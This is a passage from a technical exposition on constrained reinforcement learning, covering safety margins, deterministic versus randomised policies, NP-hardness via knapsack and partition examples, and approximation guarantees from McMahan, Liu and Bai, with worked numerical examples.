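so the usual mixture still reaches the raised threshold. If the objective is also concave, the loss is at most Δ/ζ of its range, as before. Strong duality also holds under Slater's condition, and Bai and colleagues obtain zero violation with order 1/ε² samples. However, the problem is no longer a linear program. If ζ = 0, even a finite problem may have no finite optimal multiplier, as in the earlier example with the constraint −x² ≥ 0.

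Mixing policies can help satisfy a lower bound on entropy but can violate an upper bound. Two policies that each stay in a different room forever each have entropy 0, and their even mixture has entropy ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixture therefore meets a minimum entropy of 0.5, which neither policy meets alone, but it exceeds a maximum of 0.5, which both policies satisfy.

### Deterministic policies

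*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) argues against policies that randomise, giving the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are easier to predict and implement.

Deterministic policies can also earn much less than randomized ones. In the one-step problem with a risky and a safe action and a threshold of 1/2, the only feasible deterministic policy is to always take the safe action. It earns 0, while an even mixture of the two actions earns 1/2. For any ε below 1/2, no deterministic policy is both feasible and ε-optimal, although the Slater constant is 1/2.

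The gap is often smaller in longer problems. If the decision-maker faces the same choice 100 times, without discounting and with a threshold of 50, it can take each action 50 times and earn as much as the best randomised policy.

It may be fairer to compare a deterministic policy with the best feasible deterministic policy, but even by this standard a margin can greatly reduce the reward. In the earlier problem with a good and a safe action, a decision-maker who can randomise gets a margin of Δ by taking the safe action with probability Δ/ζ, but one who cannot randomise has to give up the good action entirely, however small Δ is.

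This also makes learning harder. In the two worlds from the sample bounds, the learner now has to return the good action in World 1 and the safe action in World 2. These requirements conflict for every gap η > 0, so no fixed number of samples is enough, whatever ζ is. With randomised policies, this happens only when ζ = 0.

### Why the deterministic problem is hard to compute

With known dynamics, a linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, a result McMahan credits to a 2000 paper by Feinberg. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

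McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show where the difficulty comes from by writing the knapsack problem as a CMDP. The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The CMDP has a single state and one step per item. At each step the decision-maker either leaves the item or takes it, earning its value as reward and minus its weight as constraint signal. The threshold b is minus the weight limit. A deterministic policy is a choice of items.

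For example, suppose the limit is 50 and the items have values 60, 100 and 120 and weights 10, 20 and 30. The best choice is the second and third items, worth 220. A randomised policy can always take the first two items and take the third with probability 2/3, which gives an expected weight of exactly 50 and an expected value of 240. The linear program finds such policies easily because it can take fractions of items.

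Near-optimal solutions are easier to find than optimal ones. For a single constraint on the expected return and known dynamics, McMahan's 2024 algorithm returns a deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint exactly and achieves a reward within ε of the best feasible deterministic policy's. If no deterministic policy is feasible, the algorithm reports that.

The algorithm reverses the roles of reward and constraint by looking for the policy with the highest constraint return among those that earn a required reward. It adds to the state a demand v, which is the reward that the policy still has to earn. When the policy takes an action, it also assigns a demand to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least v.

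There are too many possible demands to consider them all, so the algorithm rounds them down to multiples of about ε/(HS), where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. Lower demands are slightly easier to meet, so rounding can't make the constraint harder to satisfy. The approximation error therefore affects only the reward.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the running time is of order H⁷S⁵A/ε³. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 5 and ε = 0.5, that is about 10¹⁵ operations, ignoring constants. The result answers a theoretical question, but the algorithm is not yet practical.

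With two constraints, even finding one feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. Suppose the task is to divide the numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 into two groups that each sum to at most 15, half the total. Only an equal division is feasible, such as 4, 5 and 6 against 7 and 8. For long lists of large numbers, no known algorithm can always find an equal division quickly. A randomised policy can satisfy both constraints in expectation by tossing a fair coin for each number.

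### Constraints on single trajectories

The coin-tossing policy usually divides unequally, and the randomised knapsack policy carries a weight of 60 in two runs out of three. Neither policy works if the limit applies to each run. That case requires an almost-sure constraint, Pr(G ≥ b) = 1, or a chance constraint, Pr(G < b) ≤ α, where G is again the total signal along one trajectory.

An anytime constraint is stricter and requires Pr(Gₜ ≥ b for every t) = 1, where Gₜ is the running total after t steps. It suits a resource that must never run out, such as fuel, because a car with an empty tank can't reach a filling station further along its route.

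A margin in the expected return does little to secure any of these. If G is between 0 and M, and C(π) ≥ b + Δ, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(G < b) ≤ 1 − Δ/(M − b),

and some distributions come arbitrarily close to this bound. With M = 100 and b = 50, a margin of 5 still allows 90% of trajectories to fall short. To guarantee at most 1%, the margin has to be 49.5, which requires an expected return of 99.5.

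A safe policy and an unsafe one can also have the same expected return. In a small problem adapted from McMahan and Zhu, a robot has one unit of charge. The first step uses one unit or none, with equal probability. In the second step, the robot can either do a job that earns a reward of 1 and uses one unit, or rest. The signal is minus the charge used, so b = −1.

One policy does the job only if the first step used no charge. It earns 1/2 on average and never runs out. Another policy does the job with probability 1/2, whether or not the first step used charge. It also earns 1/2 and has the same expected constraint return of −1, but it tries to use two units in a quarter of runs. Lowering its probability of doing the job to 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4 in expectation, but the robot still runs out in 5% of runs and earns only 0.1. The first policy has no margin in expectation, so a learner that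 requires one would reject it even though it never runs out.

Raising the threshold for every trajectory guarantees safety, but it can sacrifice too much reward. If the good action's signal is always b and every trajectory has to reach b + Δ, the decision-maker can never take that action. McMahan and Zhu use a similar example to prove that the best reward under an anytime constraint can jump when the threshold changes slightly. They also prove that randomising does not help: for any randomised policy that satisfies an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy also satisfies it and earns at least as much. The deterministic policy follows the best of the actions that the randomised policy might have taken. The knapsack problem is therefore hard for all policies under this constraint.

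Almost-sure and anytime constraints are also hard to learn, for a separate reason. If an action violates the constraint with probability one in a million, a learner needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation. Smaller probabilities require more samples, so no fixed number can certify that an unfamiliar action is safe. McMahan and Zhu give sample bounds for learning under anytime constraints, but their method adds the running total to the state and removes every action that could violate the constraint, so the learner has to know which signals are possible.

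For a chance constraint, by contrast, a margin can work if it applies to the failure probability. Once the running total is part of the state, we can define a signal that is 1 at the end if G ≥ b and 0 otherwise. The constraint then requires the expected signal to be at least 1 − α, which is an ordinary constraint on an expectation. If some policy fails with probability well below α, mixing it in creates the margin with only a small loss of reward.

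The difficulty is that the number of possible totals can double with every step. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute on random knapsack problems with only 15 items. Rounding the running totals and allowing up to 10% excess weight let them solve 100-item problems in about two seconds. They also tried lowering the weight limit first, so that the rounded solution would always be feasible. On problems with up to 50 items, this earned nearly as much even in the worst of ten trials. Leaving such a margin can therefore work well on typical problems, even though it can fail badly in the worst case.

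### Full reward with a small violation

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for all these constraints, including combinations of different types. Its guarantee is called (0, ε). The first number is the allowed loss of reward, and the second is the allowed violation. For an expected constraint, this means

R(π) ≥ R* and C(π) ≥ b − ε,

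where R* is the best reward among feasible policies of the permitted kind. The zero refers to reward, so the guarantee is the reverse of strict feasibility.

For an almost-sure constraint, every trajectory has a total of at least b − ε. For a chance constraint, the allowance applies twice, to the threshold and to the probability:

Pr(G < b − ε) ≤ α + ε.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the permitted failure probability doubles, so ε has to be much smaller than α to be useful.

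The method resembles the 2024 algorithm, but it adds to the state a requirement on the constraint return instead of a demand for reward. Each action assigns a new requirement to every possible next state. This method rounds the requirements in the lenient direction, so it never excludes a feasible policy and loses no reward. The rounding errors add up to a constraint violation of at most ε.

The running time with m constraints is of order H^(6m+1)·S^(4m+2)·A/ε^(3m) for signals between 0 and 1. In the example with H = 10, S = 20, A = 5 and ε = 0.5, adding a second constraint multiplies the time by about 10¹². McMahan shows that some such growth is unavoidable, because even finding a policy with violation at most ε is NP-hard if the number of constraints increases with the size of the problem.

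The (0, ε) algorithm allows a violation because finding even one feasible policy is NP-hard with a single chance constraint or with two almost-sure constraints. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee zero violation for all the problems that the (0, ε) algorithm covers, even if it may give up most of the reward. For one almost-sure or anytime constraint, however, the 2024 algorithm guarantees zero violation with a reward loss of at most ε.

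Running the (0, ε) algorithm with the threshold b + ε has the same drawback as for relaxed feasibility, since the best policy for b + ε may have a far lower reward than the best policy for b. In the problem of dividing numbers equally, no policy meets the raised thresholds.

These hardness results concern computing time when the dynamics are known, so more data does not help. The lower bounds on samples hold even with unlimited computing time. The two obstacles can occur separately, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes that some permitted policy has ample slack.

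| Constraint | Permitted policies | Exact feasibility and near-optimal reward in polynomial time, with known dynamics | A small margin costs little reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected returns, any number | Randomised | Yes | Yes |
| One expected return | Deterministic | Yes | Not always |
| Two or more expected returns | Deterministic | No, unless P = NP | Not always |
| One almost-sure or anytime constraint | Any | Yes | Not always |
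| Two or more almost-sure or anytime constraints | Any | No, unless P = NP | Not always |
| Chance constraint | Randomised | No, unless P = NP | Yes, if the margin is in the failure probability |

### Errors that more data cannot remove

When a learner describes a large state space with a limited number of parameters, its margin has to cover the error that remains no matter how much data it collects. If that error can make a policy's constraint return look e higher than it is, the margin must be at least e to guarantee feasibility. A margin of e can reduce the reward by up to e/ζ of its range, so the learner cannot make ε arbitrarily small.

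The linear-CMDP algorithm of Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, shows what this means in numbers. It uses one procedure to plan and another to evaluate policies, and f is the larger of their errors. For strict feasibility, the algorithm raises the threshold by 4f. Its guarantee requires f ≤ ζ/6 and allows a reward loss of up to

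16f/(ζ(1−γ)).

Liu and colleagues assume that the dynamics and signals are exactly linear in known features, so f goes to zero as data accumulates. If they are only approximately linear, f may never fall below some positive value. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, a remaining error of 0.01 requires a margin of 0.04 and can lower the return by 3.2, out of a maximum of 100. An error of 0.1 can lower it by 32. If the error exceeds 0.83, the theorem no longer guarantees feasibility.

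A limited set of policies causes a similar problem. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) studies policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. Its conservative natural policy gradient method improves the policy in small steps, adjusts a multiplier, and raises the threshold by a margin. Two fixed errors limit what the method can achieve. The error ε₁ measures how far parameter changes fall short of producing the improvements the algorithm calculates, and ε₂ is the largest difference in action probabilities between a policy one might want and the closest available one. For deterministic policies in the two-action example, ε₂ is 1/2.

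The margin includes a term φ√ε₁, where φ is a slack that some policy is known to have. More data shrinks the other terms in the margin but not this one. With order 1/ε⁴ trajectories, the average constraint return over all the policies reaches the threshold, and the average reward loss is of order

√ε₁/(1−γ) + ε₂/(1−γ)² + ε.

With γ = 0.99, an ε₂ of only 0.001 contributes about 10 out of 100, ignoring constants. Unlike the linear bound, this loss does not include the slack φ, because the algorithm measures each policy's constraint return by running the policy in a simulator. The fixed errors therefore affect only how well it can optimise.

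Bai and colleagues tested the method on a random CMDP with 50 state-action pairs and a policy based on 35 features. The violation disappeared with a margin of 0.5 but persisted without one, and the rewards were similar. This evidence is limited because it comes from one small problem. The margin in the theorem is also hard to set in practice, because ε₁ depends on which states the unknown optimal policy visits.

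A learner with an accurate simulator can at least check its final policy. With γ = 0.99 and signals between 0 and 1, about six million simulated runs are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the true constraint return is no more than 0.05 below the measured average. If the average is at least b + 0.05, the learner can accept the policy as feasible, regardless of the approximation error during training. If the average is lower, the learner can reject the policy but has no guarantee of finding a better one.
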